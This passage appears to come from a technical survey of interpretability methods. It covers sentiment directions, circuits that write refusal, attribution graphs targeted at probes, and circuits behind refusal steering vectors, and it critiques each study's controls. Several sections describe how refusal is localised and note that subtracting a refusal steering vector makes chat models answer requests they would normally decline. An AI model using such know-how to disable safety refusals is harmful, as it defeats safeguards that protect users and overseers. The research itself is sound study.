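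A harder task showed that models also store sentiment at commas. The prompts were short stories about two people with opposite tastes. In one, Carl hates parties, Jack loves parties, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends at "Jack feels very", where the model should prefer "excited" to "nervous". In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task, important heads attended from the second "Jack" and from "feels" to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Tigges and colleagues froze the attention pattern, so that the model could not attend elsewhere, and swapped parts of the stories. Swapping the commas alone reduced the logit difference by 37%, about as much as swapping the words before them (38%). When they added irrelevant sentences after each preference, the full stops that ended the preferences became more important. The full stops' effect rose from 0.29 times that of the words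 before them with no added text to 1.15 times with 22 added tokens.

The last test used real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas carry nearly half of the direction's effect. The share is only about a quarter when measured by logit difference, which fell by 18% when the direction was removed at commas and by 71% when it was removed everywhere. In a separate test, they replaced each comma's whole activation with the average comma activation, and accuracy fell by 19 points, almost the same as when they removed only the sentiment direction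 at commas. The direction therefore seems to carry nearly all the information at commas that the model needs for this task.

Tigges and colleagues did not work out which components write sentiment to the commas. They concentrated on attention heads, although they suspected that MLPs do much of the computation when a negation flips a word's sentiment. For negation, they followed only a few individual neurons whose output vectors lie unusually close to the sentiment direction. One of them, in layer 3, is active on "hesitate" after a negation. The difference between its input in "I would not hesitate" and in "I would always hesitate" came mainly from three attention heads and the MLP in layer 2. One of the heads attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but not when it is "always". Explaining negation in general would require tracing the inputs of many neurons in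 this way.

### Which components write refusal

Newer work uses direct contributions to study refusal, where a chat model declines a request. The refusal direction is typically the difference between the model's mean activations on requests it should decline and on harmless ones.

In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced this direction at the last position before the model's reply. One head in layer 16 contributed 0.74, the next two contributed 0.33 and 0.30, and many others contributed less. The ten strongest heads accounted for 45% of the heads' total on a specificity measure close to the plain contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. That is a small minority of the more than 500 heads in layers 0 to 16, but far too many to describe one by one, as was done for the sentiment circuit. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model writes along the direction. One of the ten heads writes against refusal,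 and the published scores add up to 45% only if we ignore its negative sign, so the 45% measures how concentrated the activity is, not how much of the refusal score the ten heads explain.

Reblitz-Richardson also looked at what these heads read. None of the ten simply detects harm in the request and copies it into the refusal direction. The vectors they read had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.26 with a separate direction for harmfulness. In a patching experiment on 23 pairs of matched requests, swapping the full content between the two requests moved the refusal score by 0.083. Swapping only the component along the harm direction moved it by 0.026, and swapping a random three-dimensional part moved it by less than 0.001. So harm accounts for roughly a third of the effect, though 0.026 is barely above the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and most of what determines the score is still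 unidentified.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that a sparse mechanism writes refusal. They studied four open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters and looked for a subset of components that accounts for the direction's effect on behaviour. They started with all components upstream of the layer where they extracted the direction and repeatedly discarded the one that mattered least. This left 10 to 13 components per model, or 28 to 48% of the total, which retained 88 to 101% of the effect.

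The two results are compatible because Siu and colleagues count a whole attention layer as one component, while Reblitz-Richardson counts single heads. A few attention layers can easily contain 67 important heads. Even when a sparse set of components is enough, the discarded components can still matter in some models. On their own, they accounted for only 2 to 3% of the effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B. The latter two models apparently have partly redundant ways of producing refusal.

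To see how much each component writes, Siu and colleagues took the difference in its average output between harmful and harmless requests, $r_c$, and projected it onto the unscaled refusal direction $r^*$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\|r^*\|^2}$$

With this scaling, the contributions of all upstream components add up to 1. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions in every model, sometimes from 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement. Each MLP contributed less, but MLPs made up 32 of the 45 selected components. This agrees reasonably well with the 38% in OLMo-3.

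They also report that the direction is sparse in a second sense, because 51 to 54% of its coordinates hold 95% of its squared length. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because the largest 55% of coordinates in a vector with random, normally distributed coordinates also hold 95% of the squared length. Their control, a randomly rotated copy of the direction, has almost no effect on refusal. But a rotated copy is a different direction, so it would probably have had little effect whether or not the original was sparse.

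A model may also refuse a request because it doesn't know the answer or because the request is unsafe. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same components write the directions for both kinds of refusal. They built 213 sets of four matched questions. In one type of set, the model should decline to find a phone number in two of the questions, once because the person is fictional and once because the person is real and the number is private. The other two questions are controls with nearly the same wording but ordinary answers. In versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

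Son and colleagues then defined a common direction halfway between the two and scored each head by its direct contribution to it. In Llama and Qwen, the five strongest heads sat mostly in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma, they were spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through, so there is no general rule about where in a network heads write refusal. Disabling the top five heads lowered the score along the common direction more than disabling five random heads, and copying the top five heads' outputs into runs on the control questions raised it.

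This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Son and colleagues chose the heads for writing along the direction and then measured the score along the same direction. Heads chosen this way would be expected to affect the score more than random heads. It would be more informative to test whether changing these heads makes the model stop declining or decline for a different reason. Son and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete circuit.

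### Directions taken from answer tokens

All of these traces begin with labelled texts that define the concept. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, propose to take the direction from the answer words instead. Their hypothesis is that a word, processed on its own, activates the same components that would produce it as an answer. To find the circuit for capital cities, they run the model on just "Paris" and just "Rome" and take the difference between the two final-layer vectors, $\Delta r$. Then they run it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" and record how each component's internal output changes, $\Delta o_c$. The component's score is

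$$S_c = \Delta o_c \cdot \frac{W_c^T \Delta r}{\|\Delta r\|}$$

where $W_c$ is the matrix that turns the internal output into the vector added to the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues say that comparing the two inside the component avoids noise from this matrix. But $\Delta o_c \cdot W_c^T \Delta r$ is the same number as $W_c \Delta o_c \cdot \Delta r$, so the score is the ordinary direct contribution, applied to an unusual direction.

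The method goes further by also scoring the connections between components. A head receives information through its query, its key and its value, and the residual stream that feeds all three is a sum. For the key of head $j$, the share that comes from an earlier component $i$ is

$$R_{i \to j} = \frac{\Delta o_i \cdot W_K \Delta k_j}{\Delta r_j \cdot W_K \Delta k_j}$$

Here $\Delta o_i$ is the change in what component $i$ adds to the stream, $\Delta r_j$ is the change in the whole stream at head $j$'s layer, and $\Delta k_j$ is the change in the head's key. The shares from all earlier components add up to 1. To compare the effects of the query, key and value, Saurez and colleagues run the head with all eight combinations of these inputs from the two prompts and average the effect of switching each one (its Shapley value). They then pass each component's importance back to the components that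 feed it, working from the last layer to the first. An early head can therefore get a high total even if it writes nothing along the answer direction.

Saurez and colleagues tested the method on small models from four families, with three standard tasks. In one, the model has to complete "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The geometric scores picked out heads in layers 9 to 11 that a gradient-based method also ranks highly, and the researchers describe the overall performance as comparable to that of such methods. These results support using the scores as a first pass that takes little compute. They fall well short of establishing the researchers' hypothesis that a component belongs to the circuit if and only if the two isolated words activate it differently.

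The procedure also ignores layer normalisation and every token position except the last. In the film-review task, it would miss heads 7.1 and 7.5, because they act at the word "movie". It also requires a concept with a recognisable answer word, such as "Paris". Refusal and truthfulness can take many forms in the output.

### Contributions and causal effects

A direct contribution measures what a component added in one run, which can differ from the effect of removing it. In the table at the start of this section, removing head A should lower the positive review's score by 2.4. But if another head writes little when head A is present and adds 1.6 when it is missing, the score falls by only 0.8, and an experimenter who relied on removal alone would think that head A hardly matters. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and Tigges and colleagues name it as one possible reason why their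 interventions did not account for all of the model's performance. Direct contributions can also understate a component's importance. An early head that only helps head A find the word "wonderful" has a direct contribution of zero, yet the score would fall sharply without it.

The two measures can differ widely, as the refusal experiments show. The components that Siu and colleagues selected retain 88 to 101% of the direction's behavioural effect, but their direct contributions add up to only 50 to 63% of the direction. In Qwen3-4B, the selection includes two MLPs that write against refusal, yet dropping them would reduce the set's measured effect by about 10 percentage points. Presumably they matter because they influence later components. Direct contributions are therefore best used to choose which components to patch. Patching can then measure their total effect, subject to the caveat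 about backup components.

A large contribution may also have little to do with the concept. A component that adds a long vector to the residual stream will contribute something to almost any direction, and if its output changes between two sets of texts for an unrelated reason, it will appear to write the concept. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the calculation with many random directions and seeing whether the contribution to $r$ is unusually large by comparison.

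The random directions must be chosen carefully, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Uniformly random directions mostly put little weight on such coordinates, so almost any real direction looks special by comparison. For example, the refusal direction in OLMo-3 has a cosine of 0.155 with its counterpart in the model before chat training. That is 13 times the typical value for two uniformly random directions, but only about twice the 95th percentile for random directions drawn with the activations' covariance.

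A result can also fail the stricter control. In OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the score along the refusal direction changed steadily as Reblitz-Richardson varied the text of the model's reasoning. But scores along about one in five of 500 random directions with matched covariance changed even more, so the shift was not specific to refusal.

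## Attribution graphs that explain a probe score

An attribution graph continues a trace through the MLPs by replacing their neurons with transcoder features. For one prompt, it shows which features contributed to a chosen number, which earlier features contributed to those, and so on back to the input words. The number is normally the logit of the next token, but it can also be a probe's score.

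### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked out the method that most later studies follow. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

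$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often amplify the same signal repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. But the chain may be real. Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph hides that.

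Simply swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs changes the model too much. In an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three adjustments for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, as a constant. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run, and they do the same with the scale factors of layer normalisation. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and everything between one feature and the next is now linear. The direct influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

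$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^T J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ adds at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads from the residual stream. The matrix $J$ sums over all routes between them, through the frozen attention heads or directly along the residual stream. Apart from constants, the influences on $t$ add up to its input before the threshold. The direct contributions of heads and MLPs to a concept direction add up in the same way, but here the terms are features.

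The constants appear in the graph as error nodes. These nodes influence later features but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

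$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose three features have edges of 3, 1 and −1 into the target. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This discards the sign, so a feature that lowers the target can rank as high as one that raises it. An earlier feature that supplies half the input of the first of these three has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the target, typically a tenth of all nodes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used an earlier algorithm that extended paths one step at a time and kept only the strongest at each length.

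The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by removing features from 20 prompts and measuring how later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for layers beyond those. The graphs also can't explain why an attention head attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the preceding word was "Aunt".

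### Replacing the token with a probe

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that an attribution graph for the next token can miss a concept the model has detected. In their example, a report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform …", and the model may predict "removed". A graph for "removed" explains why the model predicted that word, but not how it detected that the quotation was toxic.

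Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, keeps the construction and changes the target. If the probe has direction $\theta$ and reads the stream at layer $L$, its score is $S = \theta \cdot x^L$, and a feature's direct influence on it is

$$E_{s \to S} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < L} (d_s^{\,\ell})^T J_{\ell \to L}\; \theta$$

A token graph uses the token's vector from the output matrix instead of $\theta$. Suppose a feature is active on an insult inside the quotation, and attention carries its output to the last token, where it adds 3 to the toxicity score but only 0.01 to the logit of "removed". Pruning would drop this feature from the token graph, but it would be one of the largest nodes in the probe graph. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which Palit and colleagues used, supports both directions and logits as targets.

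The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and covered four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The toxicity data pairs toxic sentences with polite rewordings, and the sentiment data consists of film reviews. The truthfulness data contains statements such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and false versions of them. The reasoning probe separates questions that require combining two facts from questions that require only one. Each probe direction is the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token, computed from up to 5,000 examples per class. However, the published accuracies were measured with a second direction that corrects for correlated noise, so they do not apply to the directions that were traced.

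They built the main graphs at the "belief point", the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most from the layer before. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. This choice is meant to find where the model forms the concept rather than where it carries the concept forward. But Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth, and a longer vector gives a larger score at the same angle to the probe. The late layers for toxicity and sentiment may therefore partly reflect this growth. Dividing each score by the vector's length would be an easy way to check.

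### Removing the features of each graph

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and one for the next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table shows Gemma's average probe score after each removal and the share of prompts on which its most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
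|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Toxicity shows the pattern most clearly. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% and never changed the token. Removing about 350 token-only features always changed the token and barely affected the score. Truthfulness fits less well, because removing its probe-only features had a smaller effect on the score and changed a quarter of the tokens. For reasoning, all test prompts had negative scores, so a removal that weakens the signal raises the score towards zero. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits that represent a concept are causally separate from those that produce the next word.

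The percentages warrant some caution because Palit and colleagues report 50 prompts per concept, but 17%, 25% and 67% of 50 are not whole numbers. All the rates for reasoning and truthfulness would be possible with 12 prompts.

In Llama, removing the token-only features again changed every token and left the scores almost unchanged. The other half of the pattern, for the probe-only features, is much weaker. For truthfulness, the chosen layer was layer 1, where the probe's accuracy was only 55.2%. The probe graph had about 11 features of its own, and removing them changed the score by 0.001, so there was no concept circuit to separate from the token circuit. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a move towards zero, but the score passed zero and ended about five times as far from it as it started.

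### What the graphs reveal about the probes

The graphs are more convincing when used to find out what a probe responds to. Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences for toxicity so that the probe would detect harmful intent rather than keywords. Yet two features in the first layer account for much of the toxicity score. One is active on insults about a person's intelligence, the other on expletives and slurs. A regression given only which of 100 features were present predicted the score on individual prompts with a rank correlation of at least 0.66 at every layer, and 0.86 at best. The reworded sentence in each pair keeps the topic but removes the offensive words, so a difference in means picks up those words. Such a probe would probably give a high score to offensive words quoted in a neutral report, though Palit and colleagues did not test that case.

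The same analysis worked poorly for sentiment and reasoning, explaining at most 23% and 14% of the variance, respectively. One problem is that the graph explains the whole score on a single prompt, so a feature whose contribution is nearly constant across prompts can rank near the top, as the MLP did in the earlier worked example. This seems to have happened with sentiment, where the feature with the largest coefficient was present in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on good and bad reviews. Building the graph for the difference between two matched prompts would remove these constant contributions.

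Palit and colleagues also label that feature a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity graphs, and say it represents the style of film reviews in the sentiment graphs. They describe another feature as a detector of factual news claims in their main discussion and of city names in their appendix. The truthfulness data include many statements about cities, so the second label may be more accurate. Small dictionaries could partly explain such mixtures. The public cross-layer transcoders that *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) lists for these two models have 426,000 and 524,000 features, while Ameisen and colleagues used up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

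### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a graph indicates how accurate the probe is. They built graphs at every layer for 100 prompts per concept and calculated 35 properties of each graph, such as the density of edges and how concentrated the influence is in a few nodes. Averaging over prompts gave about 100 data points, one for each combination of concept and layer in Gemma. A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted probe accuracy for held-out combinations with a rank correlation of 0.91 and an $R^2$ of 0.84. Ridge regression, a linear method, reached 0.65 and 0.33. A baseline that predicted each layer's average accuracy over the concepts reached 0.08 and −0.19.

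This baseline is easy to beat because some concepts are easier to detect than others at any depth. When Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the baseline rose to 0.59 and 0.24, though gradient boosting still did better, at 0.93 and 0.85. A more serious problem is that the test combinations have close neighbours in the training data. From about layer 10 on, the graphs of adjacent layers overlap by roughly 90%, and the probe's accuracy presumably changes little between them. The model could therefore do well by matching a graph to a similar one from the layer before. Predicting each accuracy from the two neighbouring layers would be a fairer baseline.

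Holding out an entire concept is a stricter test. For Gemma, Palit and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, but give no figures for the other two concepts. For Llama, the correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Llama's overall correlation was still 0.81, but it dropped to 0.34 after subtracting the concept averages, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In Llama's reasoning graphs, the relationship with accuracy was reversed for some of the properties, with denser graphs at the less accurate layers. So the relationship may hold in Gemma, but there is little evidence yet that it holds generally.

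Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could show, without a probe or labels, how well a model has learned a concept. This cannot work as described, because each graph needs a probe direction as its target, and they got those directions from labelled examples.

### How separate the two circuits are

Much of the separation in the removal experiment follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. A probe-only feature is one that pruning dropped from the token graph because its estimated influence on the next token was small. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, removing the feature should have little effect on the token. The result was not guaranteed, since many small influences can add up, and it is decent evidence that the graphs predict the effects of removals. But two unrelated tokens would probably show the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that,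 in their own tests, an intervention is nearly certain to confirm a direct edge as long as attention stays frozen. A probe score is a linear sum of direct edges, so it is also unsurprising that the score falls when its largest contributors are removed.

The token-only features may have been unable to affect the score. A probe at layer 14 reads the stream before later layers add to it, so removing a feature in layer 20 cannot change its score. Palit and colleagues say they extracted both graphs at the probe's layer, but they don't say whether the token graph included features from later layers. If it did, the near-zero effects are partly due to those features coming after the probe.

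Their shared features also contradict the claim of separate circuits. Between 46% and 60% of the features in Gemma's probe graphs also appear in the token graphs. For toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness, removing the shared features changed the probe score more than removing the probe-only features. A more modest reading is that the two computations overlap heavily but each has some parts of its own. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar partial overlap between the features that respond most to an injected concept vector and those that most influence the next token. A feature may respond strongly but have little effect on the output because later layers filter out its contribution.

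Palit and colleagues also claim that the four concepts are nearly orthogonal in the model itself, with a cosine of at most 0.069 between any two directions. They measured this after Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its components along the earlier ones. For directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with $\theta_1$ of length one, the second becomes

$$\theta_2' = \theta_2 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)\,\theta_1, \qquad \theta_1 \cdot \theta_2' = 0$$

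The result is orthogonal regardless of what the model does. The cosine before this step would be informative, but the paper does not report it. Even a small cosine would need to be compared with chance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

A few controls would show how much of the separation comes from the model. The first is to remove random features, matched in number and distribution over layers, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does in its interventions. If removing 350 random features also changes most tokens, the 100% figure is weak evidence about the token graph. The second is to repeat the procedure using a random direction, drawn with the covariance of the activations, instead of the probe. If the separation is equally clean, it has nothing to do with concepts. Measuring the change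 in all next-token probabilities would also help, because the most likely token can stay the same while its probability falls sharply.

None of these controls would show whether the model uses the concept later. Toxicity may have no effect on the word "removed" but still determine whether the next sentence describes the message as abusive. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder graphs to look for features that represent words a model has yet to write. A direct test for toxicity would remove the probe-only features, let the model write a whole paragraph, and compare it with paragraphs written after matched random removals.

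An even more revealing test would keep the quotation and change the text that follows it. A researcher could select the probe-only features on the neutral report, then remove them when the text continues with "Is this message abusive?" If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the model stores the concept and uses it when a question requires it. If the answer stays "yes", the model may not use the information the probe reads to make its judgement, although backup components could also preserve the answer.

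## Tracing how a steering vector changes the output

Researchers can find out which components respond to a steering vector by searching for a circuit in the steered run, much as they would in an ordinary run. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). They added a refusal vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token of the prompt and the reply. Adding the vector made the models decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer requests they would normally decline.

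### The steered run as a counterfactual

Activation patching normally compares two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". With steering, the prompt is the same in both runs and the only difference is the added vector. Let each row of $H_{\text{base}}$ be the residual stream at one token when it reaches the steering layer, and let every row of $S$ be the same steering vector $s$. Then

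$$H_{\text{steer}} = H_{\text{base}} + \alpha S$$

The two runs are identical before this layer, so only later connections can carry the effect. Cheng and colleagues scored every connection, or edge, from the output of a component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{steer}} - u_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(H_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{i-0.5}{T}\,\alpha S\right)$$

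The first factor is the change steering makes to $u$'s output. The second is the gradient of the measure $m$ at the input of $v$, averaged over $T = 10$ steering strengths between zero and the full $\alpha$. This is attribution patching with integrated gradients, the same kind of averaging Marks and colleagues used. Suppose steering changes a head's output by $(2, -1)$ and the average gradient at an MLP's input is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The score is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, so passing this change to that MLP alone should raise $m$ by about 0.8.

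For $m$, Cheng and colleagues used the logit of the token the steered model would write next minus the logit of the token the unsteered model would write. A reply has many tokens, so they gave both runs the steered reply so far and compared their choices at every position. They skipped positions where the choices agreed, since there was no steering effect to explain. For example, once a reply begins with "I can't", even the unsteered model may continue with "help". They averaged the scores over the remaining positions, then repeated the procedure on the unsteered replies. They used only prompts on which steering had changed the model's behaviour, so these circuits can't explain the failures Braun studied.

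To build a circuit, they kept the highest-scoring edges and discarded any that did not lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model while holding all edges outside the circuit at their unsteered values. Faithfulness is the same ratio as before, except that $m(\varnothing)$ is now the score of the unsteered model. A value of 1 means that the circuit transmits the whole effect of steering. It does not mean that the circuit could write a reply on its own, because the other edges still supply their unsteered values. For example, a head that handles grammar identically with and without steering scores zero and is left out of the circuit, even though the model needs it to write a coherent reply.

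Testing the whole circuit also guards against a weakness of the individual scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes interaction effects that activation patching can hide when it scores components one at a time. For example, an MLP might respond only when two heads both pass on their change, in which case neither edge has a meaningful score of its own.

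### Different vectors, nearly the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues called a circuit faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the steering effect. With a difference-in-means vector, a faithful circuit needed 900 of the 8,790 edges in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect. Cheng and colleagues found and tested the circuits on the same two sets of prompts, which could make the results look better than they are, though circuits found from only one kind of prompt and reply mostly did well too. The effect is clearly concentrated in a small part of each network, but that part still has too many edges to describe one by one.

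For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two vectors by gradient descent at the same layer. They trained one to raise the probability of replies that show the desired behaviour, and the other to raise the probability of a desired reply relative to an undesired one. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet for any two vectors, about 90% of the edges in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one. Two circuits that each contain 10% of the model's edges would share about 10% of their edges by chance.

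A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. The random circuits are a weak baseline, because an arbitrary set of edges rarely forms complete paths from the steering layer to the output. A better comparison would be the circuit for steering something unrelated, such as sentiment, at the same layer. If that circuit also overlapped by 90% with the refusal circuits, the shared edges would be the usual route from that layer to the output, not specific to refusal.

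The vectors are not fully independent, since some of the replies used to train the learned vectors came from a model steered with the difference in means. Their cosine of 0.3 also means they share a component, which could produce most of the steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the steering effect of probe directions depended mainly on their component along the difference in means.

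### What an attention head does with the vector

Steering can change where an attention head attends, through its QK part, or what it copies, through its OV part. The second effect has a simple form. Write vectors as rows, let $h_j$ be the unsteered residual stream at token $j$, and let $\rho_j$ be the root mean square of the coordinates of $h_j + \alpha s$. After normalisation, the head receives

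$$\frac{(h_j + \alpha s) \odot \gamma}{\rho_j} = \frac{h_j \odot \gamma}{\rho_j} + \frac{\alpha\, (s \odot \gamma)}{\rho_j}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale for each coordinate. The head multiplies this by its combined value and output matrix $W_{OV}$ and takes a weighted sum over tokens with attention weights $A_{ij}$. Since $s$ is the same at every token, it comes out of the sum:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\rho_j}\,(h_j \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha \left(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\rho_j}\right) (s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

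Cheng and colleagues call $(s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}$ the head's steering value vector. It depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, so its direction is the same for every prompt, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text. The prompt affects only the number that multiplies this vector. Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens with $\rho$ values of 10 and 20. Dividing each weight by its token's $\rho$ and adding the results gives $0.07 + 0.015 = 0.085$. Swapping the weights gives 0.065, so the head would write the same vector about a quarter shorter. If all tokens had the same $\rho$, the attention pattern would not affect the sum.

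This formula covers only the direct effect, in which $s$ itself travels along the residual stream to the head. Earlier heads and MLPs also respond to $s$, and their outputs differ from token to token.

The algebra also suggests why attention patterns might change little. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the steered attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$(h_i + s)\,W_{QK}\,(h_j + s)^T = h_i W_{QK} h_j^T + s\,W_{QK} h_j^T + h_i W_{QK} s^T + s\,W_{QK} s^T$$

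The last two terms are the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output. So only the term $s\,W_{QK} h_j^T$ can move attention from one token to another. Other steering methods work through that term. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) analyses one that adds its vector to the queries instead of the residual stream, so it directly changes only where the heads attend.

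To find out what the heads write, Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to the steering value vectors of the most important heads. In Gemma, the highly ranked tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for one head, and "integrity" and "honesty" for another. The first head gave words for forbidding with all three steering vectors, even though one of the learned vectors looks like noise when the logit lens is applied to it directly, with top tokens such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". A head's value matrix passes on only a small part of the residual stream, so it may discard whatever hides the readable part.

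Cheng and colleagues hand-picked these examples from the top 20 tokens, and the full lists are less clearly related to refusal. The list for the sum of all the heads' vectors in Gemma is mostly punctuation and fragments of code, and at most two of its 20 entries ("sickening" and a Chinese word for "sorry") relate to refusal. It would help to know how often a person could find three fitting words in such lists for a vector unrelated to refusal.

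### Blocking one route at a time

Few of the highest-scoring edges lead to attention queries or keys. In Llama, such edges make up 78% of all possible edges but only 7.5% of the top 1,000 in the circuit for the difference in means. They are more common further down the ranking and make up 44% of the whole circuit. A gradient can also miss them, because when a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its input barely affects its output, but a large change may.

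Cheng and colleagues therefore tested each route by blocking it during steering. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far, stored its patterns, and imposed them on the steered run before it chose the next token. They froze the attention values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the direct effect of $s$, by subtracting it from the input to the heads' value matrices or from the input to the MLPs. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced steering success, averaged over steering towards refusal and away from it.

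| Blocked route | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention patterns (QK) | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| All changes in attention values (OV) | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| Direct effect of $s$ on values | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| Direct effect of $s$ on MLPs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

These averages are differences between success rates, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as percentages of performance. As shares of the steering effect, they are roughly 10%, 72%, 53% and 51%. The shares total more than 100% because the routes overlap. For example, a head's steering value vector may change the answer through a later MLP, in which case blocking either one removes the same contribution.

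The direct effect on values accounts for almost three quarters of the loss from freezing the values completely, so the steering value vectors describe most of what attention does with the vector. The test that froze attention patterns only rules out a large role for the further changes that the vector makes to attention at each step. The frozen patterns came from running a model on the steered reply, so its heads could still attend to refusal words earlier in the reply.

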